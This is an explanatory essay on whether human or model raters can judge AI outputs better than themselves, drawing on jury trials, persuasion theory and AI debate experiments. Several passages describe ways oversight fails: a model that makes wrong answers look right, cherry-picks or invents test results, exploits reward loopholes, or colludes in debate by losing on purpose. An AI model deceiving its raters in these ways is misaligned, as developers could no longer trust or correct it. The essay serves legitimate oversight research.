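# Where the courtroom analogy fails for rating superhuman AI outputs

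## The argument from juries to AI raters

Companies train large language models partly on people's opinions. A person scores a model's answer or picks the better of two, and the company adjusts the model to write more of what people liked. A rater is a person, or a second model standing in for a person, that scores or compares answers. The method works well while raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. It works less well when judging an answer requires knowledge the rater lacks, for instance when a model writes a proof in a branch of mathematics the rater never studied.

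Courts have faced a similar problem for centuries. Jurors with no training in toxicology or accountancy decide cases that depend on those fields, after listening to experts who know far more than they do. Governments imprison people based on those decisions. Some people infer that human ratings of AI outputs can stay informative in the same way. Going through both procedures step by step helps show how good that inference is.

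### A trial with expert witnesses

Suppose a factory worker in the United States sues the maker of a solvent that he blames for his liver disease. Both sides agree that he is ill but disagree about the cause.

Before the trial, each side hires a toxicologist and learns in outline what the other side's expert will say. The judge, who decides questions of law, rules on which testimony the jury may hear. The worker's lawyer has his toxicologist explain her opinion to the jury. The manufacturer's lawyer then cross-examines her, looking for a weak study, a cause she overlooked or a suspiciously large fee. The manufacturer's expert testifies next and is cross-examined too. After the closing speeches, the judge explains the law and tells the jurors how sure they must be. To find for the worker in a civil case like this one, they must think the claim more likely true than not, whereas a criminal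 conviction requires that no reasonable doubt remain. The jurors then discuss the case in private and return a verdict, which the losing side may appeal.

The fact-finder in a trial is whoever decides the disputed facts, often a jury but in many cases a judge alone. Common-law countries use an adversarial system, which is based on the idea that a neutral listener will learn what they need to know if two opposing sides each argue their case as hard as the rules allow. In some civil-law countries, the court itself leads the investigation.

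### From a rating to an updated model

Training on human ratings goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A simple version has five steps.

1. Someone supplies a prompt, such as a medical question.
2. The model writes two or more outputs in reply.
3. A rater reads them and marks the one that he or she prefers.
4. The developer collects many such choices and trains a reward model on them, which is a separate model that predicts ratings.
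5. The reward model scores fresh outputs in the raters' place, and the developer updates the original model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

The fourth step usually relies on a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model gives every output a number, r. For two outputs A and B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

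If the two outputs have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers output A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. In the fifth step, developers commonly penalize the model for drifting too far from the starting model, because a reward model becomes unreliable on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

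A verdict settles one dispute between two parties. A rating is used as one data point in a statistical fit, rather than to settle anything about the output being rated, and that fit later governs many outputs that no person reads.

### Who or what does the grading in 2026

People no longer do all of the rating, and for some tasks they do none. When a program can check an answer, by running the model's code against tests or comparing a final number with the known solution, the developer can reward the model for passing. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, write that the best current training produces models that rival the best humans in such checkable fields. They write that models lag behind in creative writing and experiment design, where developers still depend heavily on labels from human experts, ratings from language models, or both.

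The laboratories' own documents are consistent with this account but give little detail. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and the grader in reinforcement learning may be a language model or a fixed automatic reward. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning and states that the company may train on chats on which users have sent feedback with a thumbs button. Preference data can come from models as well as people, and Anthropic does not break the category down.

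Google is more explicit. Its training summary for Gemini (Google, 2026) lists "human-preference data" among the material for the later stages of training, and the same phrase appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, and the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, issued under the company's newer name, SpaceXAI, both report reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". OpenAI discloses less about ratings. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's vendors and some experienced professionals create training data, and the company may train on users' interactions with its products. The summary does not mention ratings. OpenAI's separate safety overview lists changes to its "grading during reinforcement learning" among the improvements behind Astra's better alignment.

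So several of the largest developers still use human ratings. It is unclear how much of the training signal those ratings supply, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a figure in its training summary.

Some of the grading that models now do also relies on human ratings. This grading commonly uses a rubric, a written list of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a two-part system for tasks whose answers nobody can check directly. One model reads the prompt and writes the rubric, with criteria such as factual correctness or tone. A grader model then reads the prompt, two responses and the rubric, and predicts which response is preferred. Both models are trained to make these predictions agree with a set of pairwise preferences.

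*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to long research reports. A grader model scores a report on each criterion in a rubric, and the system takes a weighted average of the scores. The model that writes the rubric earns a reward when the rubric places the report people preferred above the one they rejected. It also earns rewards for correct format and for a language model's assessment of the rubric, but only the first reward rests directly on human comparisons. If the people who compared the reports could not tell a sound report from one that merely looked sound, a rubric trained to reproduce their choices will tend to have the same weakness. Elasky and colleagues also note that attempts to fix the faults of machine ratings often bring human experts back in to design rubrics and curate data.

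Automatic checks can fail too. When Anthropic audited the computer-use tasks on which it had trained Mythos 5.1, it found that around half either rewarded the model for exploiting loopholes or contained loopholes it could have exploited. The reliability of approval is therefore a question for every kind of grader. The jury comparison is most relevant when a person or a weaker model has to judge work they could not have produced.

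### The argument, premise by premise

*Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?*, by the AI education organisation BlueDot Impact, discusses debate as a remedy for the worry that future systems may propose hypotheses and plans too complex for people to evaluate. Two models argue for competing answers, and a person picks the more convincing case. This assumes that people can follow a debate on a subject they have not mastered. BlueDot compares them to jurors, who are not experts in law or forensics but are trusted to decide on guilt after hearing the prosecution and defence.

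Another version of the comparison starts from evidence law, the rules about what a fact-finder may hear. The argument is that debates between AI systems would carry high stakes, and few human institutions hold high-stakes debates before human deciders. Parliaments and election campaigns do, but courts place more limits on the speakers and give more weight to the truth. The United States' Federal Rules of Evidence name "ascertaining the truth" as an aim. Under these rules, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and relevant evidence is normally admitted.

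Most of the rules are exceptions to that default, and many exist because fact-finders are fallible. Rule 403 lets a trial judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger that it will mislead the jury, confuse the issues or create unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Narrower rules limit the use of a person's character to show what they did on a given day, the use of out-of-court statements, and the use of old convictions or religious beliefs to attack a witness's credibility.

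The exceptions amount to a list, compiled over long experience, of arguments that mislead human decision-makers. Researchers studying AI debate could watch for the same arguments from models. They could also enforce the list by training the debating models not to use such arguments, or by having a mediator screen them out before they reach the experimental judge (the person or weaker model that decides who is right). But rules developed for questions of guilt and liability may be poorly suited to questions about protein folding or software.

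The two versions are in tension. BlueDot cites juries as a reason for confidence in lay deciders, but evidence law is largely a record of how lay deciders go wrong and what courts do to protect them. Both versions also concern debate, where a second model has a reason to attack the first, while the broader claim about ratings covers the ordinary case, in which nobody challenges the output. The full version of that claim is as follows.

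Premise 1: Jurors know far less than the experts who testify before them.

Premise 2: Jurors' verdicts nevertheless favour the side that is right often enough to carry information about the facts.

Premise 3: A rater who knows less than an AI system resembles those jurors in every respect that makes the jurors' verdicts informative.

Conclusion: Ratings can carry information about whether AI outputs are correct even when the AI system knows more than the rater.

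Few people would dispute the first premise, but "far less" can describe gaps in knowledge of very different sizes. A toxicologist and a juror are both human, and a patient expert can explain the main point in an afternoon. But BlueDot Impact concedes that a superintelligent model may produce outputs that nobody can translate into a form humans understand, with or without debate.

The second premise is an empirical claim, and trust in juries is weak evidence for it. Societies have other reasons to accept verdicts, since disputes have to end and many people think citizens should share in the power to punish. Researchers have mostly measured jury accuracy indirectly, for example by asking trial judges whether they would have decided the same way.

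The argument rests mostly on its third premise, and whether that premise holds depends on why juries do as well as they do. If ordinary people are good at telling when an expert is bluffing, they bring that skill to rating AI outputs. But if verdicts are accurate mainly because of cross-examination, long hearings, the exclusion of misleading evidence and the prospect of an appeal, the jury's record is not evidence that even an able rater will do well without them. Both presumably contribute, but nobody knows how much each does.

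The argument holds only if each feature of a trial that keeps verdicts accurate is present in AI rating, has a substitute there, or turns out not to matter. The most obvious feature to check is the opponent. A lawyer, a hired expert and a model trained on ratings are all to some degree persuaders, who gain from a favourable decision whether or not it is correct. In court, a persuader normally faces another who gains from the opposite decision. Debate is an attempt to give the rater opposing persuaders too, but BlueDot Impact lists two ways it could fail: the truth is not always the more persuasive side, and two models with a shared goal might collude, with one losing on purpose. American federal courts guard against such collusion among humans by declining to hear cases between parties who are not truly opposed. Elasky and colleagues report that experiments on debate have so far given mixed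 results.

Other, less obvious features of trials may also help jurors judge experts. Jurors have time, and the expert has not rehearsed against thousands of earlier verdicts from people like them. Some wrongful verdicts are discovered later, and rules govern what witnesses may say and what the other side may examine. AI rating has partial substitutes for several of these features, and a substitute can be better than the original. For example, a developer can ask a model the same question a hundred times from the same starting state, which no court can do with an expert.

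### How much an approval is worth

To define "informative", suppose for simplicity that a rater either approves or rejects each output, and that each output is either correct or wrong. The true-approval rate, t, is the share of correct outputs that the rater approves. The false-approval rate, f, is the share of wrong outputs that the rater approves. The likelihood ratio of approval is t / f.

The ratio matters because of Bayes' rule. If a share p of all outputs is correct, then

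P(correct, given approval) = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

The odds that an approved output is correct equal the odds before the rating multiplied by t / f. If t / f is 1, the rating doesn't change the odds, and if it is below 1, approval lowers them.

If 70 of 100 outputs are correct and a rater approves 90% of the correct ones, the rater approves 63 correct outputs. The share of approved outputs that are correct then depends on how many of the 30 wrong ones the rater also approves.

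| False-approval rate | Wrong outputs approved | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an approved output is correct | Chance that a rejected output is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 3 | 63/72 = 0.875 | 7/28 = 0.25 |
| 60% | 18 | 1.5 | 63/81 ≈ 0.78 | 7/19 ≈ 0.37 |
| 90% | 27 | 1 | 63/90 = 0.70 | 7/10 = 0.70 |

In the last row, the rater still approves nine in ten correct outputs and may feel competent, but an approved output is correct with probability 0.70, the same as without any rating. A model that improved only at making wrong answers look right would move the rater down this table.

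The same arithmetic applies to comparisons. Suppose a rater judges one correct and one wrong output independently, prefers the one she approves, and tosses a coin if she approves both or neither. She picks the correct output with probability 1/2 + (t − f)/2, which is 80%, 65% and 50% in the three rows. If correctness were the only difference between the outputs, a reward model fitted to her choices would score correct outputs higher than wrong ones by about 1.39 in the first row, 0.62 in the second and zero in the third. Training against the third reward model would not push the original model towards correct outputs.

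Two things complicate any comparison with courts. First, the value of an approval depends on how many outputs were correct before rating. If only 30 of the 100 were correct, the rater in the first row would still have a likelihood ratio of 3, but an approved output would have only a 0.56 probability of being correct. Such a low share of correct outputs is likely on tasks at the edge of a model's ability. Second, the approval count alone is very weak evidence of a rater's accuracy. The rater in the first row approves 72 outputs out of 100, and so would someone who approved 72% of outputs without reading them. Distinguishing the two raters requires ground truth, which is knowledge of the right answer that does not depend on the rating.

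The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. Criminal courts have a similar preference. They require proof beyond reasonable doubt to keep wrongful convictions rare, and accept more wrongful acquittals as a result. A rater can be strict in the same way. If she approved 60% of the correct outputs and 10% of the wrong ones, her likelihood ratio would be 6 and an approved output would be correct with probability 0.93, but she would also reject 28 of the 70 correct outputs.

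If juries do get at the truth, then lay people can keep the ratio above 1 under trial conditions. The conditions of ordinary AI rating differ in the following ways.

| | Jury trial with experts | Rating of AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of persuaders | Two opposed parties, each with its own lawyers and, if it can pay, its own experts | Usually one model; where a rater compares two outputs, neither output criticises the other |
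| Time for each decision | Days of hearings, sometimes weeks, and then deliberation | Often minutes |
| Number of decisions | One verdict by a group of jurors on one case | Thousands of ratings or more, which a reward model pools |
| Learning from verdicts | Lawyers and experts draw their own lessons from one case to the next | Training changes the model directly towards outputs that win approval |
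| Appeals | The losing party can go to a higher court, mainly over errors of law | No losing party exists; the developer may recheck a sample |
| Ground truth | Courts seldom learn for certain who was right, though new evidence sometimes exposes a wrong verdict | Developers can mix in questions with known answers, but lack such answers for the hardest tasks |
| Rules | Witnesses swear an oath and risk prosecution for perjury; trial judges exclude misleading evidence | Developers write instructions for raters and guidelines for the model's behaviour |
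| Inspection | The other side can cross-examine an expert and demand documents, but cannot look inside the expert's head | The developer can rerun the model, read its written reasoning and study its internal activity |

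## What an opponent adds in theory

Economists have tried to work out what an opponent adds by using small mathematical models of persuasion, in which every party is rational and every probability is known. Computer scientists have built similar models of AI debate. These models leave out most of what happens in a courtroom, but with them we can state exactly when a second persuader helps and when adding one makes no difference.

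### A prosecutor without an opponent

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who decides the case alone. Both know that 30% of such defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If she hears no evidence, she acquits everyone.

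The prosecutor controls only the choice of investigation: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert witness. The model describes an investigation by the probability that it incriminates a guilty defendant and the probability that it incriminates an innocent one. A perfect investigation would always incriminate the guilty and never the innocent, and the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent 3 times in 7.

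Of 100 defendants, that investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is guilty with probability 30/60 = 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, half of them innocent, although she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. If it incriminated any more innocent people, the probability of guilt would drop below 0.5 and she would acquit all 100.

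In the terms used above for raters, the true-approval rate is 1, the false-approval rate is 3/7 and the likelihood ratio is about 2.3, so a conviction is evidence of guilt. But only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence, because the judge is right no more often than if she hadn't listened. If she acquitted everybody, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. After hearing the prosecutor, she correctly convicts 30 guilty people and correctly acquits 40 innocent people, which is also 70.

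The same reasoning gives the persuader's best investigation for other starting points. In the table, the listener is either a court deciding on guilt or a rater deciding whether an output is correct.

| Share guilty (or correct) beforehand | Certainty the listener requires | Share of innocent defendants convicted (or wrong outputs approved) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 43% | 2.3 |
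| 30% | 90% | 5% | 21 |
| 70% | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| 70% | 90% | 26% | 3.9 |

A strict standard of proof partly replaces an opponent. The third row is more worrying for AI. If a rater knows that a model is right 70% of the time and approves any output that is more likely right than wrong, the rater will approve everything without seeing any evidence. The persuader then has no reason to supply any, and approval is no evidence that an output is correct. As models improve, more raters are likely to end up in this position.

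The example rests on strong assumptions. The prosecutor commits himself to an investigation before he knows what it will find. The judge knows which investigation he chose and sees its unaltered result, and no evidence emerges that he did not seek. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption of honest reporting by citing *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the United States Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They also show that the outcome stays the same if the prosecutor can withhold results, provided the judge can verify what he presents and knows which investigation he ran.

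An AI persuader can break all of these assumptions. If asked for a statistical analysis, it can try twenty ways, look at the results and present the one that reads best, while the rater sees neither the choice nor the discarded results. It can also report a test that it never ran. This freedom would not help the AI against a perfectly rational rater. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating gives a persuader more than he gets in their model. Intuitively, a listener who knows that the speaker can invent results will discount them.

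The prosecutor benefits from this freedom only when the judge fails to discount the reports. Suppose the judge believes she faces the 3-in-7 investigation, but the prosecutor secretly reports every defendant as incriminated. She would convict all 100, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 1. For rating AI outputs, then, the most dangerous assumption to lose is probably that the judge knows how the evidence was produced.

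### Reading a persuader's silence

An interested party will sometimes reveal everything even without an opponent. Suppose a seller has a certified test score between 1 and 10 for his product. He may show the certificate or keep quiet, but he cannot forge it. A seller with a 10 shows it. Buyers then infer that a silent seller has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 does better by showing his too. The same reasoning applies to each lower score, until buyers infer that a silent seller has a 1.

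This works only because buyers know that the seller has a score and wants a high price. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, give general conditions for persuaders whose information the decision-maker can verify. A strategically sophisticated decision-maker who is well informed about the relevant variables and the persuader's aims may not need competing persuaders. If the decision-maker is naive or badly informed, adding competitors is not generally enough. But when the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and sophistication.

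The result about opposed interests is good theoretical support for trusting juries, but it does not apply to ordinary ratings. In the solvent case, a juror who knows no toxicology cannot tell which studies the manufacturer's expert left out. She does not need to, because the worker's lawyer has a strong incentive to bring up the ones that hurt the manufacturer. A rater who knows no toxicology and reads a model's summary of the same studies has no lawyer to do this for her. Even if she is suspicious because she knows that training rewards the model for pleasing her, she still cannot tell which missing study to ask about.

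### When a second persuader helps

Not every second persuader helps the listener. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that a listener can end up knowing less when persuaders compete than when they collude.

In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of being highly effective for any given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better-looking drug only if they think it more likely than not to be highly effective for them. Each company decides whether to let patients find out how well its drug works for them. The table gives the share of all patients who buy from company 1, then the share who buy from company 2.

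| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Whatever company 2 does, company 1 sells more by staying silent. Revealing would show four patients in five that its drug is a poor fit, and those of them who always buy something would tend to buy from company 2. Company 2 has the same incentive, so both stay silent and patients learn nothing. If the two companies had colluded, they would have revealed everything and each sold to 34% of patients.

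The outcome changes if each company can also publish findings about its rival's drug. Each then gains by exposing the other, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium, a situation in which neither company does better by changing course alone. Gentzkow and Kamenica derive a general condition from this. Suppose that each persuader, whatever the others disclose, could alone supply any further information that all of them together could supply. Then competition never leaves the listener strictly less informed than collusion would, whatever the persuaders want. If the condition fails, there are some preferences for which competition does leave the listener less informed. (Both statements concern equilibria in which nobody picks a strategy at random.)

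If the prosecutor faces a defence lawyer and either side can order any test, one of them has something to gain from a further test as long as the judge is unsure. The prosecutor may gain if the judge is about to acquit, and the defence lawyer may gain if she is about to convict. Both have nothing left to gain only when the judge knows the truth, so she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and nobody else. But the defence lawyer must be able to test what the prosecutor tested. If he could only call character witnesses, the judge might stay as uncertain as before.

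The theorem has other conditions that courts and AI systems meet only in part. It assumes that tests require no resources, everyone sees the results, and the persuaders move at the same time. When they take turns, as lawyers do and debating models usually do, a persuader may withhold information to avoid what the others would reveal in reply. The theorem also assumes that the listener absorbs everything without effort, so no persuader can hide a rival's evidence among useless messages. This is unlikely to hold for a rater who has a few minutes to judge two models that can write pages in seconds. *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) reports that even in a simple laboratory version, a second persuader increased the amount of information revealed but did not produce full information.

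Opponents are also useful because someone has to find the evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise a model from Dewatripont and Tirole's "Advocates" (1999), in which an employer pays people to look for evidence, cannot observe how hard they look, and can tie their pay only to the final decision. Two advocates with opposed interests then serve the employer better than one unbiased investigator, because they either produce more information or cost less for the effort they make. If a single investigator finds evidence of both guilt and innocence, the two can cancel out and leave the decision where it began. Pay based on the decision then cannot reward him for finding both, because the result is the same as if he had found neither. Advocates avoid this problem because each looks for only one kind of evidence.

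AI changes these conditions in both directions. A developer can count the searches a model ran, so it is easier to reward a model's effort directly than a hired expert's. But if approval is the only reward, a model has little reason to look hard for evidence against its own answer, and nobody else is assigned to look for it. Some of an opponent's value may also come from a second look at the facts, which doesn't require opposition. In a 1998 model by Shin, which Gentzkow and Kamenica also describe, two advocates get two independent looks at the facts, while an unbiased investigator gets only one. A developer could get the second look more simply by running another search.

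### The argument for AI debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argue for an opponent in computational terms. They propose a game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then judges which model gave the most true and useful information, and each model's training reward depends on winning. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues, too, regard legal argument as a useful analogy.

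The mathematical argument replaces the human judge with a simple program that can take only a limited number of steps. That number may grow as a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube, but may not double with every added symbol. The argument then compares what this judge can settle with help from one persuader of unlimited ability and with help from two.

With one persuader, the judge can settle questions in a class called NP. These are yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that is easy to check, even if it is very hard to find. One example is whether a huge sudoku has a solution. Finding a solution may take ages, but once the persuader shows the completed grid, the judge can check it quickly. A "no" is harder to prove, because nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that a grid has no solution.

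With two opposed persuaders and enough turns, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A single persuader can show a promising opening move, but the judge cannot tell whether some reply refutes it. An opponent has an incentive to play such a reply if one exists. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most theorists believe that it includes much more, though nobody has proved it.

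Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below a million. The right answer is 78,498, but one debater, Alice, claims 78,499. She must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is false. Her opponent, Bob, points to a false half. Alice splits that half in two, Bob points again, and after about 20 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that one number is prime, instead of checking a million numbers. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

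Debate also differs from a trial in ways that may favour debate. A lawyer must argue for her client, but debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, so the rules do not force either to defend a falsehood. A debater can also win by exposing a single flaw, which keeps debates short. That rule suits a proof better than a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, where refuting one piece settles little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it.

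"AI Safety via Debate" calls its complexity argument an analogy. The argument assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never errs on the final step. But a human judge who already believes a false premise may keep believing it however good the rebuttal is.

The debaters in this argument also know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and makes the debaters learn from one verdict per question, without ever seeing the true answers. For any fixed number d above 1, the paper finds problems on which the best debaters make at most d mistakes if every verdict is right, but on which k wrong verdicts lead to at least roughly d × k mistakes. Wrong feedback can do far less damage in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess and k wrong labels add little more than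 k mistakes in the long run.

Lechner and colleagues also construct problems that opposed debaters cannot learn at all but that cooperating debaters learn after a small fixed number of mistakes, so an opponent can, in principle, be a handicap. They also doubt that computing power is the right way to model an AI's advantage over a person, and think the advantage more likely lies in having learned facts about the world that people have not. This would make debate more like the situation of jurors and experts, but it also weakens the link between PSPACE and any real rater.

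### Errors that neither side can find

The debate about primes works because Bob can always tell which half is false. Real debaters have limited ability, so a dishonest debater can, with little effort, produce an argument that the honest one cannot refute without an impractical amount of work. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls it a major obstacle for the theory and credits Beth Barnes, who worked on debate with Christiano, with pointing it out in 2020.

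Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is false, and therefore that some step is wrong, but still have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of naming that step. The dishonest debater may not know where the error is either, so cross-examining her would not reveal it. The judge also cannot side with whoever insists that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

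Researchers have responded by changing the rules of the debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when both sides have limited computing time. These protocols cover a narrower class of problems than the original proposal. In 2025 the same researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, in which a prover model splits its claim into smaller claims and an estimator model assigns a probability to each, without having to name the false one.

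Prover-estimator debate avoids obfuscated arguments when a problem can be split so that small errors in the parts do not overturn the whole answer. According to Li and colleagues, its guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it allows dishonesty on a small fraction of them. The opponent's winning reply to a dishonest prover may also depend on the prover's strategy in complicated ways, which could make training difficult.

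Li and colleagues propose their own protocol. It handles the same class of problems, but its guarantee covers each individual question, and each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one sub-claim to debate further. They repeat this until a person can judge the last sub-claim directly.

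Suppose Alice says that a modelling assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it, and she lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Each paper Bob picks at random from her list has about a 1-in-4 chance of being one that doesn't qualify, and ten picks would expose her about 94% of the time. If she lists only 50 papers, one that doesn't qualify is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol, Bob can win by pointing out that her argument is this fragile.

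The saving grows with depth. If each of Alice's claims rests on 99 sub-claims, there are nearly a million sub-claims three levels down. If Bob has a 1-in-4 chance of success at each level, he catches her in a single debate with probability 1/64, and at least once in 300 debates with probability about 99%.

The drawback is that Alice cannot win with a fragile argument even when it is true. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and collapses if one of them is wrong. That seems right for a review of the social science literature, but less so for mathematics or software, where a conclusion may depend on every one of 1,000 steps. Unless someone finds a less fragile way to split up such a proof, the honest debater's chance is back to 1 in 1,000. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially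 better if it treats human judgment as a black box, a source of answers whose inner structure it cannot use.

For some claims, random checks can replace an opponent. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) use one model and have a person check its claims. For example, a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has conflicts picks one of its J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. A flawed schedule fails that check with probability at least 1/J, however well the model argues, and the organiser accepts the schedule only after it passes enough checks. The guarantee requires known limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. Those limits are easy to state for a schedule, but it is hard to see where they would come from for a medical answer or a research plan.

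### Why comparing two outputs is not a contest between opponents

In RLHF a rater often sees two outputs and picks one. Neither output works as an opponent, although the comparison looks a little like a trial, with two sides and one winner. The model writes both outputs as replies to the prompt, and neither discusses the other. In the simple version of training described earlier, the reward model later scores each output separately, so an output gets no reward for exposing another's mistake.

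Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with an example that shows what a pairwise comparison leaves out. Someone asks where to go on holiday, and one debater answers Alaska while the other answers Bali. Comparing the two answers is already useful, because a person who can rank any two destinations will notice when the second is better. She leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Then the first debater points out that her passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A rater who only compares the two answers would choose without hearing about the passport.

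The two outputs are closer to the drug companies that can disclose facts only about their own products. An answer that discloses a shaky assumption may lose to one that makes the same assumption without disclosing it. If raters prefer the second kind often enough, training will favour answers that leave such assumptions unstated. The parallel is loose, because one model writes both outputs and the rater can learn something from their differences. If the outputs recommend different doses of a drug for the same patient, she knows at least one needs checking. But if both recommend the same wrong dose, comparing them doesn't reveal the error, and she still has to pick a winner, perhaps the one with the clearer layout.

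To turn the comparison into a contest, the developer would have to reward a second model for the opposite decision, let it examine the first model's output, and show the rater its objections before she chooses.

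## Experiments with one persuader and with two

Mathematical models are not enough to establish whether an opponent helps real listeners, who skim, lose patience and sometimes just like one speaker better. Researchers have therefore staged debates and counted how often the listener picks the right answer. Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal included a small test where debaters revealed information about an image to a judge of limited ability. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano held debates between people on counterintuitive physics questions and ran into obfuscated arguments. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues ran two reading comprehension studies and found no significant benefit from debate. But their debaters spoke only once or twice, and their judges had 90 seconds to skim the text themselves, so the judges may have given the arguments little attention.

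### Students arguing about science fiction

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the debates run longer and hid the text completely from the experimental judge. The speakers had read the text, a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. Each question had two possible answers, one of them correct. In a debate, two speakers each defended one answer. In a consultancy, a baseline the study introduced, a single speaker defended one answer, chosen at random.

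Speakers could quote from the story, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so nobody could invent one. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The consultant got twice as much, so both formats had the same amount of reading per round. The experimental judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

The 19 participants took turns arguing and judging. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debating team, and most of the others were from the research team. The questions had clear answers but were hard to answer at a glance. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the story got them wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right.

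Experimental judges stated a probability for each answer and received the score

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. This rule rewards honest probabilities and makes long sessions costly. Someone who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so by this measure the average participant would have done better to guess than to question a consultant.

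Judges in the experiment picked the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also about a third shorter. The difference in accuracy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and remains so after allowing for differences between judges. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy in June 2023, four months after data collection began, and the pool of participants changed over those months.

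Dishonest consultants deceived their listeners 40% of the time. If about half of the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that listeners believed the honest ones about 88% of the time. So listeners could tell honest from dishonest consultants to some extent, but they approved far too many wrong answers.

Michael and colleagues read through every session that ended in a mistake, about 25 in each format. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the experimental judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent with access to the story could simply have quoted it. Mistakes in debates had other causes, and a single debate could have several:

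- In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence.
- In 38%, the experimental judge overlooked a clear argument that the honest debater had made.
- In 25%, the experimental judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

Better debaters and more patient listeners could remove many of these mistakes. A better dishonest consultant, by contrast, would hide the evidence more skilfully.

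Participants also met to discuss how to question a consultant. They advised each other to ask for longer quotations, to ask about parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned, and to argue for the opposite answer and see how the consultant tried to refute it. They were cross-examining the consultant without having read the story. This sometimes worked, but a dishonest consultant could reply that the story contained no evidence for the other side. Debaters quoted slightly less of the story per round than consultants did. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so a debater needs less evidence to make it believable.

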